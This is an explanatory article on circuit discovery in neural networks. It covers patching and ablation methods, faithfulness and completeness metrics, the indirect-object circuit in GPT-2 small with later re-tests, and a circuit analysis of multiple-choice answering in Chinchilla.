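# Circuit discovery in neural networks: what it costs, how precise it is, and what it can do for AI safety

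## What a circuit is and how one is tested

A circuit is a subgraph of a neural network's computation that researchers think is responsible for one behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Circuit discovery is the search for such subgraphs. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs. The field exists because developers don't write the procedure a network follows. They design a training process that adjusts the network's weights (millions or billions of numbers), and the resulting procedure is encoded in those weights. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hope that knowing the procedure would let people monitor AI systems for dangerous reasoning and alter the mechanism behind an unwanted behaviour. A circuit is useful for either purpose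 only if it is actually responsible for the behaviour, and much of the field's technical work is meant to check that.

### The model as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Circuit research still uses the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which calls this vector the residual stream. The stream starts as an embedding, which encodes the token itself, and then passes through a series of layers containing attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. An attention head moves information from one token's stream to another's, while an MLP block transforms each token's vector separately. Both read the stream through a linear map, compute something, and add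 the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a logit, or raw score, for every token that could come next, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

Because components only add to the residual stream, the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. A later component takes this sum as its input, so an experimenter can change the term from one earlier component, called an edge, and leave the rest alone. A head in the tenth layer has a direct edge from a head in the second, regardless of what the seven layers between them do.

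In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) draw the whole graph this way, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes, and count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments. The model has only 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks across its 12 layers. It has so many edges partly because each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which determine which tokens the head attends to, and a value, which supplies what it copies.

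A circuit consists of some of these nodes and edges. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a subgraph of the model's graph that is responsible for some behaviour, and most later work follows this definition. Besides heads and MLP blocks, researchers have used whole layers, single neurons, and features as nodes. Features are directions in a model's activations (its internal values on a given prompt) that stand for a concept.

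### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

To learn whether a component matters for a behaviour, researchers change its output and watch the model's answer. Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should finish with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which calls for "Paris". As a measure, take the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". With invented numbers, the procedure goes like this:

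1. **Clean run.** Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and store the output of every component. The logit difference is 4.
2. **Corrupted run.** Run the model on the Louvre prompt. The logit difference is −3, because the model now prefers "Paris".
3. **Patched run.** Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component, say the MLP block in layer 6, with its stored value from the clean run. Everything after that point recomputes as usual. The logit difference is now 0.5.

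The patch has moved the answer 3.5 of the 7 points that separate the two prompts. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, calculates the score as (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted), which here is 3.5/7 = 0.5. Repeating the third run for every component maps where the model handles the difference between the two landmarks.

The map shows only that difference. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a component that deals only with the language or the kind of question has much the same value in both runs, and patching it changes little. To find where the model represents the language, one would patch from "Il Colosseo è dentro" instead. Task datasets usually pair every prompt with a corrupted one because the corrupted prompt determines what the experiment tests.

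The direction of patching also affects what the test shows. Copying clean values into a corrupted run, as above, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose that component C gives the right answer only if A and B both supply correct values. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still wrong. If C needs only one of the two, denoising A restores the behaviour, while noising A does no harm because B still supplies a correct value. Denoising can also make late components look more important than they are. A clean value from a late layer already contains the work of every earlier component that fed into it, so a full restoration does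 not show that the patched component did the job by itself.

Patching a component changes the input to every later component. Patching an edge is more precise because the replacement value reaches only one chosen destination, but it takes more compute because the model must run once for each edge on each prompt. Attribution patching reduces the compute by using gradients to estimate all the effects at once.

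### What to put in place of a missing part

Patching components one at a time suggests which ones belong in a circuit. To test the circuit as a whole, researchers remove, or ablate, everything outside it. They have to decide what counts as removal, and they use three main kinds of ablation.

Zero ablation sets a part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later parts may rely on the average output as a constant, which zero ablation removes. They also found the results noisy, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the part's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the set, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps whatever is constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name at all. Resampling ablation uses the part's output on a corrupted prompt instead, so it is the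 same operation as noising. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer resampling ablation in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, citing the argument that both zeros and averages push a model into internal states it would never reach by itself.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings are known. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses only one thing carried by a particular edge, the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this edge under zeroing, which destroys the positions, but not under resampling, which leaves them intact. Three search algorithms had seemed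 to miss part of the true circuit in such models, but all three recovered it perfectly once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the reference circuit.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Hanna and colleagues spell out the intervention for a circuit made of edges. Let z(u) be the output of component u in the current run, z′(u) its output on the corrupted prompt, and i(u,v) equal 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Each component v then receives

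Σ [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ],

summed over all earlier components u. With every edge in the circuit, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none, it is the model on the corrupted prompt.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing methods of circuit discovery, turn the result into a score:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is a measure of performance, usually the average logit difference between right and wrong answers. G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with everything ablated. Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the empty circuit 0.2 and the circuit 2.6. Then faithfulness is (2.6 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.4/2.8 = 0.86, so the circuit recovers 86% of the performance lost when everything is ablated. Subtracting the empty circuit's score matters more when the ablated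 model still does fairly well. If the empty circuit had scored 1.5, the same circuit's faithfulness would be (2.6 − 1.5) / (3.0 − 1.5) = 1.1/1.5 = 0.73.

The score can be above 1 or below 0. Models contain components that push against the right answer, so a circuit that leaves these out can outperform the full model and score above 1. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how models pick up labels from examples in the prompt, reports that 189 attention heads did better alone than the intact model, while a random set of heads did much worse. A score below 0 means the circuit does worse than the model with everything ablated, which happens when it keeps the harmful components but leaves out the ones that outweigh them. A small denominator exaggerates both effects, so a modest change in the logits produces a very large ratio when the full model barely prefers the right answer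 on a prompt.

Whether a score above 1 is good depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers have used one word for both finding the parts that help with a task and finding all the parts that affect it, and they propose a measure for each aim. Both measures score circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges up to all of them. The first is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards scores above 1, and the second is the area between the curve and 1, which penalises them.

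A circuit's faithfulness score also depends heavily on how it is measured. Miller and colleagues retested a published circuit for the indirect object task, in which GPT-2 small must name the person who receives something. Ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score substantially, to a median well above 100% in one version. Replacing ablated activations with resampled values instead of averages lowered it. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few at tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it badly on many individual prompts. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that some tests inflate accuracy by keeping every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the discovery algorithm had rejected. This raised circuits' apparent accuracy by between 22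 and 85 percentage points compared with tests that keep only the chosen edges.

Tests of circuits are also subject to sampling error. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined claims that some small set of heads passes a threshold of success, in cases where the best set fell just short. Estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported the claim 38% of the time. They also prove that certifying a claim about a mechanism takes at least log(1/α)/D* interventions on average, where α is the tolerated risk of error and D* is the information per intervention that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. At a 5% risk and a D* of 0.01, that comes to about 300 interventions. Certification can be practical. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, they certified 220 of 223 claims, nine in ten of them within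 the range of interventions they had predicted.

### Completeness, minimality, necessity and sufficiency

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either one succeeds. Each circuit is perfectly faithful by itself, but an account that names only one is wrong about how the model works, and disabling that one would not stop the behaviour.

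To address this, they test for completeness, meaning whether the circuit includes every part that matters. They remove the same set of components K from the circuit and from the full model, then compare the results. If the circuit is complete, m(C without K) stays close to m(G without K) for every possible K. In the imagined model, if K is the whole first circuit, nothing remains of the circuit, but the full model still performs the task using the second, so the two scores differ. A circuit of 20 components has about a million subsets, so in practice researchers test a sample of them and search for those that produce a large difference. Researchers can also ablate the entire circuit and see whether the behaviour disappears, which takes less computation.

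A circuit is minimal if every part of it is needed. The other two criteria are not enough on their own, since the whole network is a faithful and complete circuit for anything it does. Wang and colleagues count a component as needed if removing it makes a large difference in at least one setting, even if only after other components have been removed, so redundant components can qualify. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several strengths of minimality. A circuit may fail when any single component is removed but still work when several are removed together, as could happen if two components cancel each other out. The strongest version requires the smallest faithful circuit that exists. Few papers attempt that, and Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest set of components. They suggest judging size and performance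 together, so that recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components counts as more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

Necessity and sufficiency apply to single components as well as to whole circuits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of subject–verb agreement, calls a component necessary if mean-ablating it brings the model's preference for the correct verb close to zero. It likens this to completeness, because ablating everything that matters should leave the model near chance. Sufficiency corresponds to faithfulness. A component or circuit is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other components. Neither property implies the other, as the example of A, B and C showed.

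### The workflow and its costs

Passing all these tests would establish where in a network a behaviour happens, but not what the parts do. Explaining that is a separate and usually slower job. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual method for finding a circuit in five steps, which differ in how much human work and computation they need.

| Step | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the task | Pick a behaviour that the model shows and build a dataset that elicits it | Human labour |
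| 2. Choose the units | Decide whether nodes are heads and MLP blocks, neurons or features | Human judgement, but little time; features first need training of their own |
| 3. Localise | Use patching or gradients to separate relevant nodes and edges from irrelevant ones | Computation, where an algorithm runs the search |
| 4. Describe and validate in a loop | Guess what each part does, design an experiment to test the guess, revise | Human labour |
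| 5. Validate finally | Measure faithfulness, completeness and minimality | Computation, plus labour for any custom tests |

The third step also used to take people a lot of time. Conmy and colleagues automated it with an algorithm that works backwards from the output and deletes edges that make little difference. Automated extraction still takes considerable computation, even on small models. Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits, or roughly ten hours each, from models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

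Algorithms of this kind only identify the subgraph. In the fourth step, researchers use intuition to form a hypothesis about a component, then build an experiment for that component alone. Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely show this cycle of guessing and testing, and present only the resulting description. The abandoned hypotheses and the hours spent on them mostly go unrecorded, so it is hard to tell from published papers how much labour an explanation takes.

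The tasks studied so far are a poor guide to how hard the next circuit will be to find. Researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability", and attempts on arbitrary tasks have gone less well. People also define the tasks, and a network may not divide its computation the same way. A dataset built around one task could therefore mix several mechanisms or capture only part of one.

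## A circuit found by hand: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

The most studied circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for naming the recipient in a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". The team, mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, traced this behaviour by hand through 26 attention heads, running one patching experiment after another, and worked out a job for each group of heads. Three papers in 2024 retested the result with stricter methods, so there is good evidence on how reliable a circuit found by hand is.

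### The task and its prompts

In the example, "John" is the subject and occurs twice, while "Mary", the indirect object, occurs once. A short rule gives the right answer: collect the names, drop any repeated ones, and output the one left. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because this rule gave them something specific to look for inside the model.

The prompts come from 15 sentence templates, filled with 100 English first names and a handmade list of 20 places and objects. Each filler is a single token, so positions line up across prompts. The templates come in two orders, with the repeated name either first or second in the opening clause. A corrupted prompt keeps the template but uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave an apple to". The sentence still needs a name next, but no name is repeated to indicate which one.

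The averages for mean ablation also come from these corrupted prompts. Averages over the original prompts would preserve the information that a name is repeated, because every original prompt repeats one. An early version of the work mistakenly used the original prompts, and ablating the heads that detect repetition then seemed to have little effect.

The measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 prompts it averages 3.56, and the model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Producing the right name is harder. The model gives it an average probability of only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because the name must then rank above every other word too. The circuit describes how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, but doesn't explain why the model predicts a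 name at all.

### Path patching

Activation patching on a head also picks up effects that pass through other heads. To find out which heads feed which, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which isolates the direct route from one head (the sender) to a chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of later heads. The procedure has four steps:

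1. Run the model on the original prompt and on its corrupted partner, and store every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted run. Hold all other heads at their original values, and let the MLP blocks recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver takes in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

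Because the other heads stay fixed in the second step, the sender can influence the receiver through MLP blocks but not through those heads. The researchers averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts, so one sweep over the model's 144 heads repeats the procedure more than 28,800 times.

### Tracing the answer back from the output

The researchers began at the last word of the prompt, "to", where the model has to predict the name. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large direct effect on the logits. Corrupting head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer, then head, counted from zero) lowered the logit difference sharply. These heads put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, and the more attention they put on a name, the more they raised its logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed the vectors of many names through each head's weights.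 The name that went in was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these three the name mover heads.

Corrupting two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raised the logit difference, which means they work against the right answer. They attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads and speculate that they help the model make less confident predictions, since the training loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

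The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's query helps determine where it attends, so they patched paths into the name movers' queries. This identified four heads that attend from "to" back to the second "John". When the researchers corrupted the signal from these heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four are called S-inhibition heads because they suppress attention to the subject.

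An S-inhibition head could steer the name movers away from the word "John" or away from the place where "John" first stood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that changed the name, the position or both. When they reversed only the position, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred the wrong name. When they reversed only the name, it was still 1.77. All six combinations they tried fit a simple sum fairly well:

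logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name.

The position signal is 1 if correct and −1 if reversed. The name signal is 1 if correct, 0 if random and −1 if reversed. Position counts for more than twice as much as the name. The position signal seems to encode relative position, because putting extra text in front of the sentence left the logit difference unchanged.

The S-inhibition heads do not attend to the first "John" directly, so they must get its position from earlier heads. Path patching into their values identified two kinds: duplicate token heads, which attend from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads, which attend from the second "John" to the word just after the first. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue repeated text. After A has been followed by B, they raise the logit of B when A appears again. They rely on previous token heads, which mark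 each token with the one before it. In this circuit, the same mechanism signals that a name has occurred before, and where. Altering the position signal in the duplicate token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

| Class | Heads | Job in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
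| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Do the same by way of the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
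| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly take over the copying if the name movers are ablated |

The circuit's 26 heads make up 18% of the heads in the model, but Wang and colleagues put the circuit at 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position and include it only at the positions where it does its job. They also left every MLP block intact in all their tests. Ablating any single MLP block after the first had little effect, but ablating all of them after the first lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads can't do the task without MLP blocks whose role nobody had worked out.

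### Backup heads and the trouble with ablating one head

Most classes contain several heads with similar functions. To check for name movers they had missed, the researchers ablated all three known ones at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching, heads that had barely affected the output before were now writing the answer. They kept eight of these as backup name mover heads, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers. The others vary, and one favours the subject. The negative heads also pushed less against the right answer, and head 10.7 even began to favour it.

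This makes single-head ablation misleading. Suppose a name mover adds 2 points to the logit difference, and ablating it leads the backup heads to add 1.8 points more than usual. The measured drop is 0.2, so an experimenter would conclude that the head hardly matters, although it contributes 2 points on an ordinary prompt. Path patching to the output avoids this error because it holds the backup heads at their original values, so they can't respond. A backup head ablated by itself will also look unimportant, even though it would keep the behaviour going if someone disabled the name movers. Similarly, if someone tried to remove a harmful behaviour by ablating the heads that normally produce it, backup heads could keep it going.

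Wang and colleagues guess, but did not test, that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

### How the circuit scored

With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. The circuit therefore kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, which is the faithfulness figure later papers usually quote. This ratio does not subtract what an empty circuit would score.

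A naive version of the circuit, with half as many heads, does at least as well on the same faithfulness test. The researchers built it by leaving out the backup heads, the negative heads and some of the weaker early heads, which left 13. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1.

To test completeness, the researchers first removed random sets of heads or entire classes of heads from both the circuit and the model. The circuit's scores stayed close to the model's, whereas the naive circuit's did not. The researchers then ran a greedy search, which builds a set one head at a time, to find removals that made the circuit and the model differ. It found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. On this test, the hardest, the full circuit did about as badly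 as the naive one. The researchers could not interpret the sets, but the gap means that heads outside the circuit can make a large difference when certain combinations are missing.

The circuit did better on minimality, though the test was lenient. A head passed if removing it changed the score after some set of other heads had been removed, and every head changed it by at least 1% of the original logit difference. Removing duplicate token head 0.1 after the others in its class lowered the circuit's score from 1.90 to 0.60, while removing backup head 9.0 changed it by at most 0.04. The test counted changes in either direction, so head 9.6 passed because removing it after the other two name movers raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

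### Using the circuit, and what it cost to find

If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the object away. The logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone did not cause the errors.

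The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit's mechanism, but the success is modest, since they say that people could have found such prompts without the circuit, given enough effort. The circuit doesn't fully explain the failure either. On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", which never happens on the prompts used to find the circuit.

One member of the team spent about an hour thinking before finding these prompts, the only recorded figure for labour. The paper has five authors but doesn't give the hours or computing time for the rest of the work. The team does report skipping some checks for lack of time, such as confirming from the weights how the duplicate token heads detect a match. Conmy, who also worked on this circuit, later wrote with colleagues that circuits of this kind took "considerable effort and intuition". Researchers had to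 run long series of patching experiments, then change the dataset or the units and start again until the explanation satisfied them. Producing the prompts must have been a small part of the work, since templates and word lists can generate as many as needed.

### The re-tests of 2024

Miller and colleagues got the median score above 100% by ablating edges at the token positions named in the circuit. This version matches the original hypothesis best, since Wang and colleagues had specified such edges but tested whole heads. Ablating at every position or averaging over fewer corrupted prompts lowers the score, and the original test used only about seven prompts per template. The circuit also scores higher when the repeated name comes first in the sentence, although the proposed rule ignores order.

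The percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.6. Dividing the averages gives 2.3/2.55, or 90%, while averaging the two percentages, 80% and 600%, gives 340%. The original 87% comes from dividing averages, which hides this kind of mismatch on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for the middle half of prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points. Under another test, the researchers might have drawn the circuit's boundary elsewhere, though none of this makes the heads' roles wrong.

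Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests with set pass marks. They used resampling ablation on edges. An ideal circuit would have to pass three tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each beat the other on about half the prompts, with 40% to 60% allowed. The circuit beat the model on only 24%.
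- **Independence.** Once the circuit is ablated, what remains should give scores unrelated to the full model's. The scores were still related (p = 0.01), so some information about the task survives outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. Some edges failed, and about 20% of them could go with little effect on faithfulness.

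The circuit failed all three tests. The first two failures are consistent with the greedy search, which had already suggested that the circuit was missing parts. The third failure is partly due to a difference in criteria. Under Wang and colleagues' looser criterion, the backup heads qualified because other heads had already been removed. Shi and colleagues removed edges from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head has little effect, so some of its edges were likely to look superfluous.

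The circuit did much better in Shi and colleagues' easier tests, which compared it with random circuits. It was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those containing 90% of the model, and ablating it did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size. But the researchers warn against relying on damage alone, because when they used corrupted values, ablating the circuit had a larger effect than ablating the entire model.

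In the third re-test, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the circuit's worst cases instead of its average. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and ran the circuit on all million pairs. They then compared its predictions with the model's using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another (0 means they are identical). If the model were certain of a name, a divergence of 7 would mean that the circuit gave that name a chance of about one in a thousand.

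| Corrupted prompt | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place and object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Same place and object as the original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |

The first row is a harsh test. With a different place and object mixed in, the circuit's top prediction in many of the worst cases was "them", which suggests that it no longer detected whether a name should follow. Wang and colleagues never claimed to explain how the model detects this. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test by pointing out that the proposed mechanism doesn't depend on the place or the object, so changing them shouldn't affect the prediction.

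The second row is harder to dismiss, because it follows the original pairing and the failures are in the choice of name. In one prompt, Alicia and Steven have fun at a hospital, and then "Steven gave a kiss to". The full model predicts "Alicia", but the circuit predicts "Steven", with a logit more than five points higher than that of "Alicia". The other worst cases look just as ordinary. By the same measure, a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to compare years never exceeded 0.60.

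Many of the failures involve kisses or necklaces, and grouping all the prompts by object confirmed that the circuit does especially badly on romantic ones. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit stay inactive in most contexts and switch on for romantic ones. They have not identified these parts, and the dataset contains only eight objects, so the circuit could do even worse on others. Such a mechanism would barely affect an average over many prompts, but leaving it out would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to use a circuit to guarantee what a model will do.

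### What is left of the original account

The claims about what individual heads do have held up best, partly because much of the evidence for them involves no ablation. Wang and colleagues ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, unrelated to names or gifts. The two previous token heads attended to the preceding token more strongly than any other heads in the model. Two of the duplicate token heads were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the same token, and two of the induction heads were among the top five on the corresponding test. The evidence is weaker for the three heads with less distinct attention patterns, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9.

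The overall route from repeated name to S-inhibition to name mover also looks sound. Random circuits perform much worse, and an automatic search by Conmy and colleagues later recovered a circuit made up entirely of heads from the original list. But these 26 heads are not a complete and exact account of the task. The circuit includes edges that do little and leaves out parts that determine the answer on some normal prompts.

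In Nanda, *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, two of the original researchers listed things they still did not understand, including what the MLP blocks contribute, how the model encodes the position signal, and when backup heads take over. Conmy also notes there that GPT-Neo, a model of the same size, handles the task by combining MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium and again found a few heads that directly affect the output, but some of these heads attend to neither name.

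## The same methods on a 70-billion-parameter model: multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and was already far behind the best models when Wang and colleagues studied it. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried the same kind of hand analysis on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model about 600 times larger. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP block, which makes 5,200 components, compared with 156 in GPT-2 small. The team used existing methods to find the components that output the answer to a multiple-choice question, but only partly worked out what those components compute.

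### Knowing the answer and finding its letter

Lieberum and colleagues took their questions from MMLU, a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on topics from high school biology to professional accounting, and kept six topics on which Chinchilla does especially well. Each prompt lists four answers labelled (A) to (D) and ends with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter. A model has to work out which answer is right and then find its letter. They studied only the second step and left the recall of facts to later work. Matching an answer to its letter follows a short algorithm, and circuit analysis had already succeeded on tasks of that kind.

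The second step also distinguishes the large model from the smaller ones. The team scored three Chinchilla models both by the letter each chose and by the answer text to which each assigned the highest probability. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

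The 7-billion-parameter model has some of the knowledge but can't use it to choose the correct letter. To confirm this, the team wrote questions that need no knowledge, such as which option matches the word fragment "concent". Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller two divided their probability evenly among the four letters, so they recognised the format but couldn't identify the answer.

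Answering multiple-choice questions does not require 70 billion parameters, however. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that the smaller models failed because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, and results from later models are consistent with that guess. Mueller and colleagues found that a version of Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters got every question right in a test where the prompt states the answer.

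### Direct logit attribution

Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the output by path patching, which takes separate runs for every head. Direct logit attribution estimates the direct effects of all components from one ordinary run. It works because the residual stream is a sum of component outputs. At the last token, the model divides this sum by its root mean square (RMS, a measure of its size) and multiplies by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits. If the RMS stays fixed at its value from that run, each component contributes its own separate share of the logits. For a component with output f, the share is

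Δ = W_U · f / RMS.

Adding the same amount to the logits of all four letters doesn't change which is highest, so the team took each component's contribution to the correct letter and subtracted its average contribution to A, B, C and D. Suppose a head adds 1.5 to the logit of A, the correct letter, and 0.3 to each of the others. The average is 0.6, so its net direct effect is 0.9. A component that raises all four logits equally scores zero, so the analysis leaves out how Chinchilla comes to answer with a letter.

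Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had sizeable effects and many had small ones. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks), less than 1% of the model's components, accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. The sum excludes components that consistently push against the right letter, whereas Wang and colleagues had included such heads in their circuit.

The team could then limit patching to this shortlist, which takes 45 patched runs for each pair of prompts instead of 5,200. They also copied the outputs of all 45 components at once from one prompt into a run on another with a different correct letter. This recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first prompt's letter. Like any patch late in a model, this shows that the choice of letter passes through these components, but not that they make it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore call such a set a cross-section of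 the circuit. They did not test it for completeness or minimality.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is what it writes straight to the output. Its total effect also includes whatever later components do differently because of it. Activation patching measures the total effect, because all later components are recomputed after the patch. If a head adds 2 points to the right letter and a later MLP block subtracts 1.5 as a result, the head's direct effect is 2 but its total effect is 0.5. A head that writes almost nothing to the output can still have a large total effect if other heads depend on it.

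In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Head L24 H18 (layer 24, head 18) had a small direct effect but by far the most striking total effect, because it supplies information to other heads on the shortlist. An early component that acts only through others has no direct effect, so it would not have made the shortlist.

Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for the first mismatch. They suggested that late parts of the model might weaken logits that are too strong, or that mixing activations from two prompts might have side effects. More strangely, a component's total effect varied widely from prompt to prompt, and when the correct letter was B, nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect. The team had considered dropping components with a low total effect to guard against false positives, but gave up the idea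 because of these results.

A companion study, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), makes the first suggestion more plausible. It ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as the model completed factual statements. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLP blocks, which normally push down the model's top answer, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so a layer with a direct effect of 2 points would have a total effect of about 0.6. Late MLP blocks in the larger model could likewise cancel part of what a patch adds, but nobody has checked this for the multiple-choice task. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, so the study also showed that dropout isn't necessary for backup heads to form.

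### How the letter gets chosen

To see what the 32 heads do, the researchers looked at where each one attends from the last token. They sorted the heads into four rough groups:

- **Correct letter heads** attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit.
- **Single letter heads** mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is.
- **Uniform heads** attend about equally to all four letters.
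- **Amplification heads** attend to the last few tokens and may strengthen a signal that is already there.

Most of the 13 MLP blocks favour one or two particular letters. Chinchilla's accuracy therefore comes from a combination of parts, many of which could not pick the right letter alone.

The correct letter heads attend to the letter of the right answer. The token "B" comes before the text of answer B, and a transformer reads from left to right, so the token can't contain information about that text. The heads therefore need information from elsewhere to attend to the right letter. Using path patching, Lieberum and colleagues traced part of this information to heads they call content gatherers, of which L24 H18 is the most important. These attend to the end of the right answer's text and carry information from there to the last token, where it shapes the queries of the correct letter heads.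 The researchers call this part of the analysis preliminary, and they did not find out how the content gatherers select the right answer.

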